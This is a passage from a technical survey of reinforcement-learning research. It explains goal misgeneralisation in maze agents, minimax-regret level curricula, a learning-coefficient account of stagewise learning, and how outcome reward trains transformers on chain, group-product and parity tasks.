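- In a distinguishing level, some policy that is best for the proxy goal earns less than the maximum true reward. Most levels with the cheese elsewhere are of this kind, since the mouse can go to the corner and stay there.

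A level with the cheese elsewhere is still non-distinguishing if walls cut the cheese off completely. Every policy then earns nothing, so training on that level doesn't favor either goal.

Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training. Ordinary training aims for the highest average return over a fixed mixture of levels, and in practice it stops somewhat short of the maximum. Call the shortfall it may leave ε, and scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that always pursues the proxy matches the best policy on the non-distinguishing levels and loses at most 1 point on each of the others, so

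average return of the proxy policy ≥ best average return − α.

If α is no larger than ε, the proxy policy is therefore an acceptable result of training. This is the first theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, which also covers performance after training. Suppose 90% of the levels used after training are distinguishing and the proxy policy falls more than 0.8 short of the maximum on each. Its average return is then more than 0.72 below the best, even if α was 0.01 and it lost at most 0.01 in training.

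The theorem establishes only that ordinary training permits the proxy policy, not that a learner will end up with it.

### Minimax regret

The second theorem concerns a different objective. Instead of fixing the mixture of levels, let an adversary choose the levels where the agent's regret is greatest, and look for the policy that does best against that adversary:

minimise over policies the maximum over levels of (best return in the level − the policy's return in the level).

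The adversary raises the proxy policy's regret from about α to nearly 1 by moving the cheese away from the corner. It can't do the same to a policy that goes to the cheese wherever it is.

If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is best in every level, so its maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore in every mixture of levels, including the one it meets after training. Conversely, any policy that stays within ε of the best on every mixture satisfies this objective to within ε. The argument doesn't depend on the proxy, so the designer doesn't need to know which proxy to guard against.

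An adversary that minimises return would favour levels that nobody can solve, which teach the agent nothing. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, unsolvable levels took up about 80% of the adversary's collection for most training mixtures, though they made up about 18% of the randomly generated corner levels. Maximising regret avoids this because the best possible return in an unsolvable level is also zero, so the agent's regret there is zero.

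The guarantee weakens when the agent can't see everything that matters. Suppose the cheese is hidden in one of two rooms and there is time to search only one. Any policy then has an average regret of at least a half across the two possibilities. Once the policy's regret in all other levels is below a half, the minimax objective no longer rewards improvement there, even where a perfect score is possible. A refined objective can address this by continuing to reduce regret in those remaining levels.

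Training also has to find such a policy. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) gives the usual result for setups where a "teacher" picks the levels and a "student" learns the task. If the two reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its strategy alone, the student's policy minimises maximum regret. In practice, training may never reach an equilibrium.

### Three ways to choose training levels

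Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared one method with a fixed mixture and two with a regret-seeking adversary. All three update the policy with PPO.

Domain randomisation is ordinary training on random levels:

1. Generate a fresh batch of levels from the fixed mixture.
2. Run the policy in them and update it.
3. Repeat with a new batch.

Prioritised level replay keeps a store of levels on which the agent does badly. The experiments used a version called robust prioritised level replay, which alternates at random between two kinds of round:

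1. In a search round, generate fresh levels, run the policy without updating it, and estimate its regret in each. Store the levels with the highest estimates and discard the lowest.
2. In a training round, draw levels from the store, favouring high regret. Update the policy on them and revise their estimates.

If 1% of levels are distinguishing, a fresh batch of 256 contains two or three of them. An agent that reliably reaches the corner has little regret in the other levels, so the distinguishing levels stay in the store and return in later training rounds. But the adversary can only replay levels that random generation has produced.

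ACCEL, short for "adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels", adds a third step. After each training round, it randomly edits the levels it has just used, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and stores the edited versions with high regret. One distinguishing level can thus produce many similar ones. In the main experiments, the edits could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one, so the first distinguishing levels still had to be generated by chance.

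Both adversarial methods need an estimate of regret. The practical estimate subtracts the policy's latest average return in a level from the highest return any run has earned there. For comparison, the experimenters also used the exact best return, which they could compute because the mazes were small.

### How rare the informative levels can be

The experiments covered two more environments. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese and a dish usually share a cell, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. In Keys and Chests, adapted from one of Langosco and colleagues' tests, the mouse collects keys and earns a point for each chest it uses a key to open. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so gathering every key is a good strategy. The distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that still gathers every key wastes time on keys it can't use.

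The share of distinguishing levels ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten, with tests on new levels from the distinguishing generator:

| Environment | Share needed by domain randomisation | Results with regret-seeking adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | About 10% | All versions held at 1%, and some below |
| Cheese on a Dish | About 1% | Most versions did better than domain randomisation below 1% |
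| Keys and Chests | About 10% | ACCEL held at every share with exact regret, but did worse than domain randomisation with estimated regret |

Below these shares, the agents trained with domain randomisation still did well on ordinary levels, but in distinguishing levels they used the same skills to pursue the proxy goal and scored highly on it.

ACCEL with exact regret generalised well in all three environments at every share of distinguishing levels above zero. At a share of one in 100,000, the training settings imply that a run in either cheese environment sampled only about 16 distinguishing levels among its 1.6 million fresh levels. Copying and editing those levels was enough for ACCEL to generalise well.

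All methods used the same number of steps for policy updates, but the adversarial methods also ran extra episodes to score levels, and their training took roughly twice as long. In Cheese on a Dish, training longer with domain randomisation helped but did not close the gap. At a share of 0.1%, it gradually overcame the proxy when training continued beyond 200 million steps. At lower shares, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most adversarial methods did after 200 million.

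The thresholds depend on how prominent the proxy is. In Cheese on a Dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues encouraged the proxy by repeating the dish's position in six of the network's input channels and giving the cheese only one. With a single channel for each, even domain randomisation was fairly robust at small shares. Adding channels for the dish made it much more vulnerable but had little effect on the adversarial methods.

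A high average can also hide specific failures. The experimenters took one trained mouse from each setting and tested it in a single maze, placing the cheese in each of 122 positions in turn. Some mice trained with an adversary still did not reliably reach the cheese when it was in certain positions.

### Why regret estimates failed in Keys and Chests

The practical estimate of regret relies on the agent having done well in a level at least once. In a distinguishing level of Keys and Chests, chests are scarce and the agent rarely gets a high return by luck. The highest recorded return may then be far below the best possible, so the estimate can be low even though the agent's true regret is high.

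Suppose the best possible return is 2.8 in each of two levels:

| | Average return | Highest return so far | Estimated regret | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few chests | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Many chests | 2.0 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The adversary selects the level with many chests, although the agent has more to learn from the other level. ACCEL makes the error worse by filling its store with variations on the level with many chests. This is probably why ACCEL performed worse than domain randomisation, which samples the rare levels at their natural rate.

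Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, found the same weakness in mazes where a locked door only occasionally blocks the way to the goal. At each point of a run, their replacement estimate adds the reward so far to the critic's discounted estimate of future reward. If that total starts at 0.3 and later reaches 0.8, the best policy can earn at least 0.8 and the agent's regret is at least 0.5, provided that the environment is deterministic and the critic is right. A level can therefore receive a high score without the agent completing a successful run.

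An overly optimistic critic can give high scores to unsolvable levels, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. This rule also excludes solvable levels until the agent first solves them. In their experiments, the new estimate improved every adversarial method they tried.

Another score avoids estimating the best return. If the agent solves a level with probability p, the level's "learnability" is p(1 − p), which is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses this score to choose levels. The score suits a learner that needs tasks of the right difficulty, but it could miss an agent that consistently pursues a proxy goal. A mouse that always runs to the corner and never touches the cheese has p = 0 in a distinguishing level, so the level scores zero.

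### Why the simpler policy can come first

When the proxy policy and the right policy are both acceptable, something other than reward determines which one the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues suggested that proxies are often easier to learn, either because they use simpler features or because the agent meets them more often than the real reward. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post from 2022, gives a geometric reason. A simple goal fixes fewer of a network's parameters, so more parameter settings produce it and training is more likely to reach one.

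*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) turns this intuition into a theorem about an idealised learner. It measures complexity with the local learning coefficient, λ, which *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced for neural networks in general. λ describes how quickly the set of nearly-as-good parameter settings shrinks as the tolerance for extra regret decreases.

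If a policy has two parameters, w₁ and w₂, and its regret is w₁², then w₂ has no effect on regret, and the settings with regret below e form a strip whose area is proportional to e^(1/2). If regret is instead w₁² + w₂², those settings form a disc whose area is proportional to e. The exponents, ½ and 1, are the learning coefficients. Reducing e a hundredfold leaves a tenth of the strip's area but a hundredth of the disc's. The solution with the lower coefficient is simpler in the sense that it needs less precise parameters.

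The idealised learner takes no steps through parameter space. It starts with some weight on every parameter setting, and after n episodes it multiplies each setting's weight by e^(−n × estimated regret). Take a small region around a solution with regret G. Only settings whose extra regret is below roughly 1/n keep much of their weight, and their volume is proportional to n^(−λ), leaving aside slower-changing factors. The total weight of the region is therefore about

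e^(−nG) × n^(−λ).

Now compare a simple policy with regret G₁ and coefficient λ₁ with a complex policy that has a lower regret, G₂, and a higher coefficient, λ₂. Their weights are equal when

nG₁ + λ₁ log n = nG₂ + λ₂ log n.

Write δG for G₁ − G₂ and δλ for λ₂ − λ₁. The learner then switches from the simple policy to the complex one at a number of episodes n* that satisfies

n*/log n* = δλ/δG.

For δλ = 10 and δG = 0.01, the right-hand side is 1,000 and n* is about 9,100. The switch is abrupt because the weights depend exponentially on both terms:

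| Episodes n | Cost of extra regret, nδG | Cost of extra complexity, δλ log n | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50.0 | 85.2 | 2 × 10¹⁵ to 1 for the simple policy |
| 8,000 | 80.0 | 89.9 | 19,000 to 1 for the simple policy |
| 9,118 | 91.2 | 91.2 | Even |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 92.1 | 2,700 to 1 for the complex policy |

The formula leaves out smaller terms, which can move the exact point of the switch.

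In the cheese maze, the proxy's extra regret is roughly proportional to the share of distinguishing levels. If that share falls by a factor of ten, δG falls to 0.001 and n* rises to about 117,000. If the share is zero, δG is also zero, and the simple policy keeps its advantage however long training lasts. By the same reasoning, an adversary that makes distinguishing levels more common should make the switch happen earlier, although the theorem covers only a fixed mixture of levels.

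### From "up and left" to the cheese

Elliott and colleagues tested whether networks trained by gradient descent behave in a similar way. They used an open 11-by-11 grid without inner walls and trained a network with REINFORCE. In 60% of episodes the cheese was equally likely to be in any cell, and in the rest it was in the top left corner. The discount factor was 0.98. These settings most often produced three clear stages:

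| Stage | Behaviour | Mean estimated learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
| 2 | Takes a shortest path to the corner, passing through the cheese if it lies on such a path | 126 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 |

Regret stayed roughly level within each stage and dropped quickly between them, while the estimated complexity rose. The complexity figures are averages over 25 runs and vary considerably, with a standard deviation of 85 in the last stage.

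In the first stage, half of the mouse's actions on the top row are attempts to go up through the wall, so it takes about twice as long as it should to reach the corner. From ten cells away, this delay lowers its discounted reward by about 0.19 points with a discount factor of 0.97, but only 0.09 with 0.99. A higher discount factor therefore weakens the incentive to move to the second stage, and in the experiments it did delay that stage. With a factor of 0.99 and random cheese in 60% or 70% of episodes, the mouse went directly from the first stage to the third.

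If training stopped during the second stage, the mouse would prefer the corner, though further training would have made it seek the cheese. The agents in the frozen T-maze changed in the opposite direction, from using the signal everywhere to ignoring it near the goals. The mouse changed differently because it kept meeting levels where going to the corner lost reward.

### What the theorem does not cover

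The theorem describes how weight moves among all possible parameter settings. Gradient descent follows one setting at a time and can get stuck where the idealised learner would not. Elliott and colleagues state that the relationship between the two is an open problem, so n* can't be used to predict how many episodes a real network needs. The theorem also requires that no episode return more than the best expected return from its starting state. Deterministic environments like this grid satisfy that condition if the network can represent an optimal policy, but many random ones don't.

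The experiment supports the predicted pattern of falling regret and rising complexity, but it doesn't show that complexity causes the delay. Interference between skills, as in the two-context bandit, can also make a learner move through plateaus one at a time.

Estimates of λ are somewhat uncertain. The researchers add noise to a trained network's parameters, keep them close to their starting values, and measure the average rise in regret. The interpretation of this estimate is sound near a local minimum of regret, but a plateau may surround a saddle point instead. The estimate also fell during the last stage while the policy hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as the network moving to a simpler representation of the same behaviour, so λ measures a property of the parameters as well as of the policy.

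### Old goals in later training

A learner's history can affect which proxy it ends up with. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in random mazes. Twelve agents had only one goal, and the other 96 then trained on a second. Brown and Young tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects by putting both objects in a maze and recording which one the agent reached first.

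Nothing in training determined how an agent should choose between two objects, but the choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of pairs not used to fit the scores. Shape generally mattered more than colour. But in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Which feature is easier to learn evidently depends on the objects, the network and the details of training.

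Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second, even for features that the new goal lacked. The old object was absent from these mazes during the second stage, so a preference for it did not reduce reward and training did not discourage it. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent relied on that feature more and learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red cross and then a red diamond would value the diamond shape less than if the first goal had not been red. Reversing the order of the two goals could change the final preferences considerably.

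An early cue that keeps working can hold back learning about a better one, which matters for a curriculum that begins with easy, uniform levels. Brown and Young did not study location cues like the corner, and a distinguishing level penalises the old cue directly, so the effect may be weaker there.

### A correct reward in levels that training can reach

Minimax regret protects only against errors that lower the agent's reward. Suppose a programmer detects success by checking whether the mouse is in the top left corner, because the cheese was there in every level they looked at. When the cheese moves, the mouse is still rewarded for reaching the corner. A corner-seeking mouse then has no regret, so the adversary gains nothing by selecting the level. The adversary can do harm when the reward contains other mistakes. If a rare level gives a large reward for something undesirable, an agent that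 ignores it has high regret there, and the adversary will return to that level until the agent learns to take the reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct in distinguishing levels, but acknowledge that designers are likely to get it wrong in rare cases.

The adversary also has to be able to reach the informative levels. When the training mixture contained no distinguishing levels, neither prioritised level replay nor the main version of ACCEL found any. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that moved the cheese anywhere in the maze, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralisation even though the original mixture had no distinguishing levels. Someone still had to make the cheese's position editable. That is easy in a simulator where every object has coordinates, but harder if nobody has thought of the feature that separates the two goals. If no distinguishing level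 is available before deployment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite one alternative, in which the agent detects unfamiliar situations and asks an expert what to do.

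## Chains and group products: learning to reason from final-answer reward

The mouse in the cheese maze needed levels where its heuristic failed. A learner may also need easy tasks, because hard ones can leave it without any usable signal. The risk is greatest with outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Developers commonly use it to train language models on mathematics, where the models write out intermediate steps before answering. The steps receive no separate reward, so the final reward is the only evidence of which ones mattered. In 2026, several research groups studied this problem on tasks simple enough to analyse mathematically.

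### Following a chain to its end

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) uses a task with two separate chains of n points each. The input lists all the links in arbitrary order and then names a starting point. The model outputs points one at a time until it outputs the last point of either chain. The reward is 1 if that chain contains the starting point and 0 otherwise.

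If the links are A→B, B→C, C→D and P→Q, Q→R, R→S, and the starting point is B, the output "C, D" earns 1 and the output "C, R, S" earns 0. The output "A, B, C, D" also earns 1, because detours don't affect the reward.

The model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It could name the end of the chain straight away, but not reliably. A transformer with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed number of rounds of parallel computation for each output, however long the chain is. Ran-Milo and colleagues show that if such a network could always find the end in one step, it could also work out the combined effect of a long list of rearrangements of five objects. Most complexity theorists believe that computations of this kind can't do that. The same argument applies to any fixed number of intermediate steps, so the number of steps has to grow with the chain.

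Even a single-layer transformer can solve the task in more than one way if the number of steps is unlimited. The efficient way, called chain traversal, is to move to the next point at every step. A model can also wander, stepping backwards most of the time, forwards occasionally, and almost never onto the other chain. It still earns nearly full reward because it eventually reaches the right end. On a five-point chain, a model that must step forwards from the first point, but does so only a quarter of the time from later points, takes 112 steps on average to get from the first point to the last, whereas chain traversal takes 4.

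These two solutions earn the same reward only if jumps between chains are negligible. Suppose each step has a 0.1% chance of a jump that leaves the model equally likely to finish at either end. The wandering model then loses about 5% of its reward and the direct one about 0.2%, because a longer walk has more steps at which a jump can happen. The theory therefore assumes that jumps are fairly common at the start of training. Otherwise the model might begin close to one of the two solutions, and their rewards would be so similar that training would barely favor either.

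### Why long chains alone teach nothing

The proofs apply to a single-layer transformer with a simplified form of attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input the network uses. At the start of training, the transformer is somewhat more likely to step forwards than backwards. Training uses the exact gradient, so there is no sampling noise.

A simplified model that never steps backwards shows the main effect. Suppose each step goes forwards with probability s and otherwise jumps, after which both ends are equally likely. A starting point m steps from the end then earns

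½ + ½sᵐ

on average, and the slope with respect to s is ½msᵐ⁻¹.

| Steps to the end | Reward at s = 0.6 | Slope at s = 0.6 | Slope at s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 1.46 |
| 20 | 0.50002 | 0.0006 | 1.35 |
| 50 | 0.50000 | 0.0000000003 | 0.14 |

If every training example is 50 steps long, the slope is practically zero and s barely changes. Examples of one to four steps have large slopes and raise s. Once s reaches 0.9, the long examples have useful slopes too. The learner needs no schedule for this, because the short examples dominate the gradient until s is high enough for the long ones to contribute.

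Ran-Milo and colleagues prove both halves for the full model. In the first theorem, a fraction c of the training examples start within some fixed distance of the end, and the rest start at a distance proportional to n. After a training time of order n²/(cε²), the model steps forwards with probability at least 1 − ε from every point that isn't an end, so the rule also works from starting points farther away than any in training. The theorem assumes there are no examples of intermediate length, but this is probably needed only for the proof, since the experiments worked without it.

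The second theorem assumes that every training example starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end. The model's behaviour then stays within ε of its initial behaviour for at least time ε²e^(κn), where κ is a positive constant. With exact gradients, larger batches would not shorten this time.

### From chains to equations

For the chain-task experiments, the researchers dropped most of the simplifying assumptions and trained all of the network's parameters on sampled data from a small random start. A model trained on examples of all lengths on 12-point chains solved 99.3% of test examples, and it solved 94.2% of them by chain traversal. Another model, trained only on examples at most four steps from the end, solved every test example by traversal, including those 11 steps away. This is good behavioural evidence of a global model, though only for graphs of the size used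 in training.

The researchers then trained two existing language models with three billion parameters each, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Each problem was a shuffled list of equations with 15 variables, such as x₁₄ = x₇ + x₁₁, in which all arithmetic is modulo 2. The model had to find the value of one variable, and its difficulty level, from 1 to 15, reflected the longest series of dependent equations leading to that variable. Every test problem was at level 15:

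| Levels in training | Qwen, test accuracy | Llama, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only 15 | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% | 98.6% |

The answer is always 0 or 1, so the models trained only on the hardest problems did about as well as guessing. The models in the last row had never trained on a problem as hard as those in the test.

Mixed training also covers more kinds of problem, so variety could explain the gain. To test this, the researchers compared two training sets, each with three levels and the same share of the hardest problems. Qwen scored 96.8% after training on levels 5, 10 and 15, but 52.9% after training on levels 13, 14 and 15.

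A second experiment started with a small model trained on worked solutions with up to ten arithmetic operations. The test problems needed 20, and a problem counted as solved if any of 128 attempts was correct. The model solved 43.2% of them after further training on 20-operation problems alone, and 84.8% after training on a mixture of problems with 10 to 20 operations. The easiest problems in the mixture were as long as the longest the model had already seen, so whether a problem is "easy" depends on the learner.

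When Ran-Milo and colleagues trained language models only on very easy problems, the skill did not carry over to the hardest ones, although training on four-step problems had been enough in the chain task.

They also checked Qwen's written solutions for the efficient method, using a version of the task where the relevant equations form a single chain. Another language model judged that 98 of 100 correct solutions traced the chain back from the target and then computed forwards. Written steps don't always show how a network reaches its answer, but this result agrees with the theory's prediction that training favours the direct route.

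Easy examples can also be necessary in supervised learning. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, study a function that applies 2k rearrangements in a row, half of them given in the input and half hidden. They prove that a broad class of methods used to model gradient descent needs data or computation exponential in k to learn this function from full-length examples alone. Adding shorter examples makes polynomial amounts of both sufficient, whether the learner sees them in order of difficulty or all at once.

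### Gaps between easy and hard

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) asked in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* how evenly the difficulties should be spread. Their task is to multiply elements of a group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rearrangements of five objects. The network can already apply one operation correctly, but it must learn which operation in the input comes next.

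If Δ measures how much more likely the right next step is than a random one, the success rate on problems with L steps is close to Δᴸ, apart from lucky guesses. The gradient from those problems is proportional to

Δᴸ(1 − Δ).

The first factor suppresses the signal from long problems while the network is unreliable, as in the chain task. The second weakens the signal from short problems once the network has nearly mastered them. If the next length is two or three times longer, its gradient grows before the current length's gradient fades, and the learner moves steadily from one length to the next. If the next length is much longer, training on the short problems must keep raising Δ with an ever weaker signal, and the reward on the longer problems stays near zero for a long time before suddenly rising. Huang and colleagues call the steady progression an implicit curriculum because it emerges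 from a fixed mixture of problems.

This can be reconciled with the chain theorem, which allows a wide gap between near and distant starting points. The theorem guarantees only polynomial time, and the long plateaus that Huang and colleagues describe are also polynomial. The tasks differ too. In the chain task, every input contains all the links of both chains, so a step is equally hard wherever the model starts. In the group task, a longer problem lists more operations, which makes it harder to pick out the right one.

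In a small experiment with lengths of 5, 15 and 45, progress on each length led to progress on the next. With lengths of 5 and 35, reward on the longer problems stayed near zero throughout. Huang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to multiply whole numbers. When trained on three-digit or four-digit numbers alone, the model passed 90% accuracy within 100 updates, but when trained on five-digit numbers alone, it was still at zero after 1,000. In mixtures with small gaps between lengths, accuracy on each length rose sharply soon after accuracy on the one before it. With large gaps, such as 3, 6 and 9 digits, the model never solved the longest problems.

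Supervising every step also removes the obstacle. Huang and colleagues prove that the same network then learns much longer products than it can from outcome reward alone. This supervision requires correct intermediate steps, which outcome reward was meant to make unnecessary.

### Parity by hand

Slow progress on long problems could also be a sign of local optima. *RLVR Landscapes for Iterated Multiplications Can Be Benign* (Rubin and Ringel, 2026) tested this on a related task. The learner reads T elements one at a time and writes one token, or symbol, after each. It gets a reward of 1 if the last token is the product of all the elements and 0 otherwise, whatever it wrote before.

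The basic learner is a table. At each step, it looks up the entry for the current element, the token it has just written, and the step number, and that entry specifies what to write next. The table is called untied because each step has its own entries, whereas in a tied table all steps share them.

The simplest product is parity, where each element is a bit and the answer is 1 if the number of ones is odd. A correct table keeps a running parity, copying its previous token when the new bit is 0 and flipping it when the new bit is 1. It can also swap the labels on its intermediate tokens, using 1 for even and 0 for odd, as long as a later step swaps them back.

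Suppose there are three bits and the second step writes 0 whatever the first bit was. Take two inputs that differ only in the first bit, such as 010 and 110. The learner treats them identically from the second step on, so it gives both the same final answer. The correct answers are opposite, so exactly one of the two is right. The reward is therefore ½, the same as for guessing, and nothing the third step does can change it. Ignoring the second bit has the same effect. Rubin and Ringel call a step "dead" if it loses a bit in this way.

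A step can also lose the running parity only some of the time. If the second step writes 0 whenever the second bit is 0 but works properly when it is 1, half of the inputs earn ½ on average and the other half earn 1, for an overall average of ¾. If the third step also has the opposite convention, the inputs that earned 1 earn 0 instead, and the overall average is ¼. In general, a table with k of these half-resets and no dead steps earns an average of ½ + 2^(−k−1) or ½ − 2^(−k−1).

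For three bits there are 1,024 tables:

| Reward | 0 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 5/8 | 3/4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tables | 4 | 32 | 64 | 824 | 64 | 32 | 4 |

Most of the landscape is a plateau, because about 80% of these tables earn exactly ½. For ten bits the share is 99.3%, and only 512 of about 275 billion tables are perfect.

### A route that never loses reward

Rubin and Ringel analyse this landscape with tools from the physics of spin glasses, magnetic materials in which the forces between atoms conflict. Each atom has a spin, and the conflicts typically create many arrangements of spins whose energy no small change lowers. Each table entry corresponds to a spin, the token it holds corresponds to the spin's direction, and energy is the negative of reward.

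In an untied table, the reward is linear in the probabilities at each entry, so the analogy applies to policies that choose their tokens at random. If a policy at a local maximum mixes two tokens at some entry, both must be equally good there, and the policy can switch to either one without changing the reward. Every local maximum therefore connects, at constant reward, to a deterministic table, which leaves a finite number of tables to study.

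The main theorem assumes an untied table and independent, uniformly random inputs. Under these assumptions, any table can be made perfect by changing one entry at a time without ever lowering the reward. The theorem covers groups and also quasigroups, whose multiplication tables contain each element once in every row and column but need not satisfy the other rules of a group.

The proof repairs the table one step at a time. A step is faulty if two inputs with different running products lead to the same token at that step.

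1. Find the first faulty step. Before it, each token stands for exactly one running product, so the correct new product is known for every entry at this step.
2. Set each of those entries to the token that gives its product the best chance of a correct final answer, with all later steps as they are. This cannot lower the reward.
3. If two products still share a token, some other token is unused, because there are as many tokens as products. The next step's entries for the unused token are never visited, so changing them costs nothing. Fill them with the best continuation for one of the two products.
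4. Switch that product to the unused token. Its chances cannot get worse. Repeat until every product has its own token, and then move on to the next faulty step.
5. When no faulty steps remain, correct any wrong answers at the last step. Each correction raises the reward.

Take a parity table that writes the first bit, then always 0, then the third bit. The repair looks like this:

| Change | Reward |
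|---|---|
| None | 1/2 |
| Third step: after a 1, write 1 if the bit is 0 | 1/2 |
| Third step: after a 1, write 0 if the bit is 1 | 1/2 |
| Second step: after a 1, write 1 if the bit is 0 | 3/4 |
| Second step: after a 0, write 1 if the bit is 1 | 1 |

The first two changes affect only unvisited entries. They earn nothing by themselves but make the later improvements possible.

The route is also short. For a product of eight elements from a set of five, the construction needs at most about 600 changes, whereas the slow climbs in the section on epistasis could take exponentially many steps. The difficulty here is finding the route across the ties.

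### Crossing the ties

Rubin and Ringel compared two ways of training untied tables. The first, a random search, changes one entry at a time and keeps any change that doesn't lower the reward. The second imitates policy gradient training with almost no entropy bonus, gradually shifting each entry's probabilities towards its better tokens. Both used exact rewards, averaged over all inputs. The table shows how many runs found a perfect policy:

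| Task | Random search | Plain training | Training with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, 10 bits | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Addition modulo 5, 8 steps | 60 of 60 | 17 of 60 | 59 of 60 |
| Quasigroup, 8 steps | 60 of 60 | 23 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Quasigroup, three versions with mixed lengths | 36 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 36 of 36 |
| Quasigroup, 7 steps, sees three elements ahead | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

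The random search succeeded every time, as expected if the landscape has no traps. The theorem covers only tables that read one input element at a time, so these runs are the main evidence that there are no traps in the last two rows.

Plain training does worse because, when several tokens are equally good at an entry, it spreads the probability evenly among them and stays there, whereas the search tries them at random. Training also receives no gradient at an entry it never visits, so a learner that has become deterministic cannot make the free preparations in the proof.

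For the resets in the last column, Rubin and Ringel replaced the probabilities at 2% of the entries with random ones every ten rounds for the first thousand rounds, and then let training continue. This rescued almost every run except in the last task, where the average reward still rose from 0.76 to 0.94. An entropy bonus of the right size rescued 32 of the 36 mixed-length runs but made little or no difference elsewhere, and a somewhat larger bonus undid the gain.

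The parity calculation suggests why the size of the entropy bonus matters. In the spin-glass model, a higher temperature corresponds to a larger bonus. Perfect tables dominate at low temperatures, but above a critical temperature (about 0.025 for ten bits), chance-level tables dominate because there are so many more of them. The change is abrupt, and the critical temperature falls as the number of bits grows.

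### When the traps are real

The theorem fails if the inputs are correlated. Rubin and Ringel tested parity with bits that repeat the previous bit 90% of the time, and they examined every possible table for up to eight bits. They counted a table as a trap only if no series of changes could improve it without first making it worse. With eight bits, only 2,432 of about 35 million local maxima were traps, but the random search still ended in one from about 12% of its starting points.

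All the traps were myopic heuristics that ignore one or two of the bits. A table that ignores one bit and uses its neighbour's value instead is right 90% of the time. A table that makes two such guesses is right 82% of the time, because the answer is still correct when both guesses are wrong. Learning to use an ignored bit initially lowers reward by up to 0.04, and this fitness valley keeps the learner from leaving the shortcut. The traps vanish when the bits are independent.

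Tying the table across steps creates traps even with independent inputs. An entry that is unused at one step may be in use at another, so the search can no longer prepare entries without affecting the reward, and a change that repairs one step can damage others. In 12 runs on a tied version of the seven-step quasigroup task, the random search never found the best policy and got stuck at rewards between 0.83 and 0.98. An exhaustive check confirmed that ten of the endpoints were traps, but reached its size limit before settling the other two. The valleys around such traps are tiny, with wrong answers on only a few specific inputs, but most starting points lead to a trap.

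### Strong entropy in a small transformer

A transformer uses the same parameters at every step, like a tied table, but it also receives position information, so it can learn to act differently at each step. Rubin and Ringel showed that a transformer with about 791,000 parameters can learn to imitate random untied tables. They also trained it to imitate successive tables along routes found by the random search. Moving in a straight line between the resulting parameter settings caused no loss of reward in 159 of 180 cases, and the largest loss was 0.002. The network's landscape therefore also contains routes with almost no loss, but the experiment used supervised learning to lead the network along them and didn't test whether learning from reward alone would find them.

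They then trained the same kind of transformer from scratch on reward for the last token only. A curriculum began with sequences of one element and added another whenever accuracy passed 90%. With no entropy bonus, or with a bonus weight of 0.1 or less, all runs were at chance on sequences of length 8. With a weight of 0.3, five of eight runs on addition modulo 5 and three of eight on the quasigroup exceeded 95% accuracy at that length. Some of these runs reached lengths of 18 to 20.

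The bonus was 10 to 100 times larger than usual, and the best size depended on the task. At a weight of 1, all five runs on addition modulo 5 did well and two of five on parity succeeded, but the quasigroup runs fell back to about chance. Parity was the easiest task for the tables but the hardest for the transformer, so results for tables do not predict which tasks will be hard for a network.

Before trying such strong bonuses, Rubin and Ringel tried several training algorithms, curricula, adaptive batch sizes and other forms of exploration, alone and in combination. All of them failed at length 4, so the curriculum wasn't enough without the bonus. They couldn't directly reset a table entry in a network, and the closest substitute, shuffling the meanings of the tokens for a whole episode, helped only slightly.

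### Which remedy fits which failure

A run that stays at chance accuracy could be in any of these situations. In the long-chain theorem, the exact slope is exponentially small, and the remedy is to add shorter problems. Sampling noise also makes the slope harder to estimate. In the simplified chain model with 20 steps and s = 0.6, a learner would need millions of episodes just to estimate the slope's direction. Larger batches can help with noise, but they can't replace short problems when the slope shrinks exponentially with length.

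On a plateau where policies earn the same reward, the learner has to keep changing its policy without any gain in reward. Resets and entropy bonuses can both make it do so. Shorter problems help only indirectly, by giving the learner fewer steps at which to lose information.

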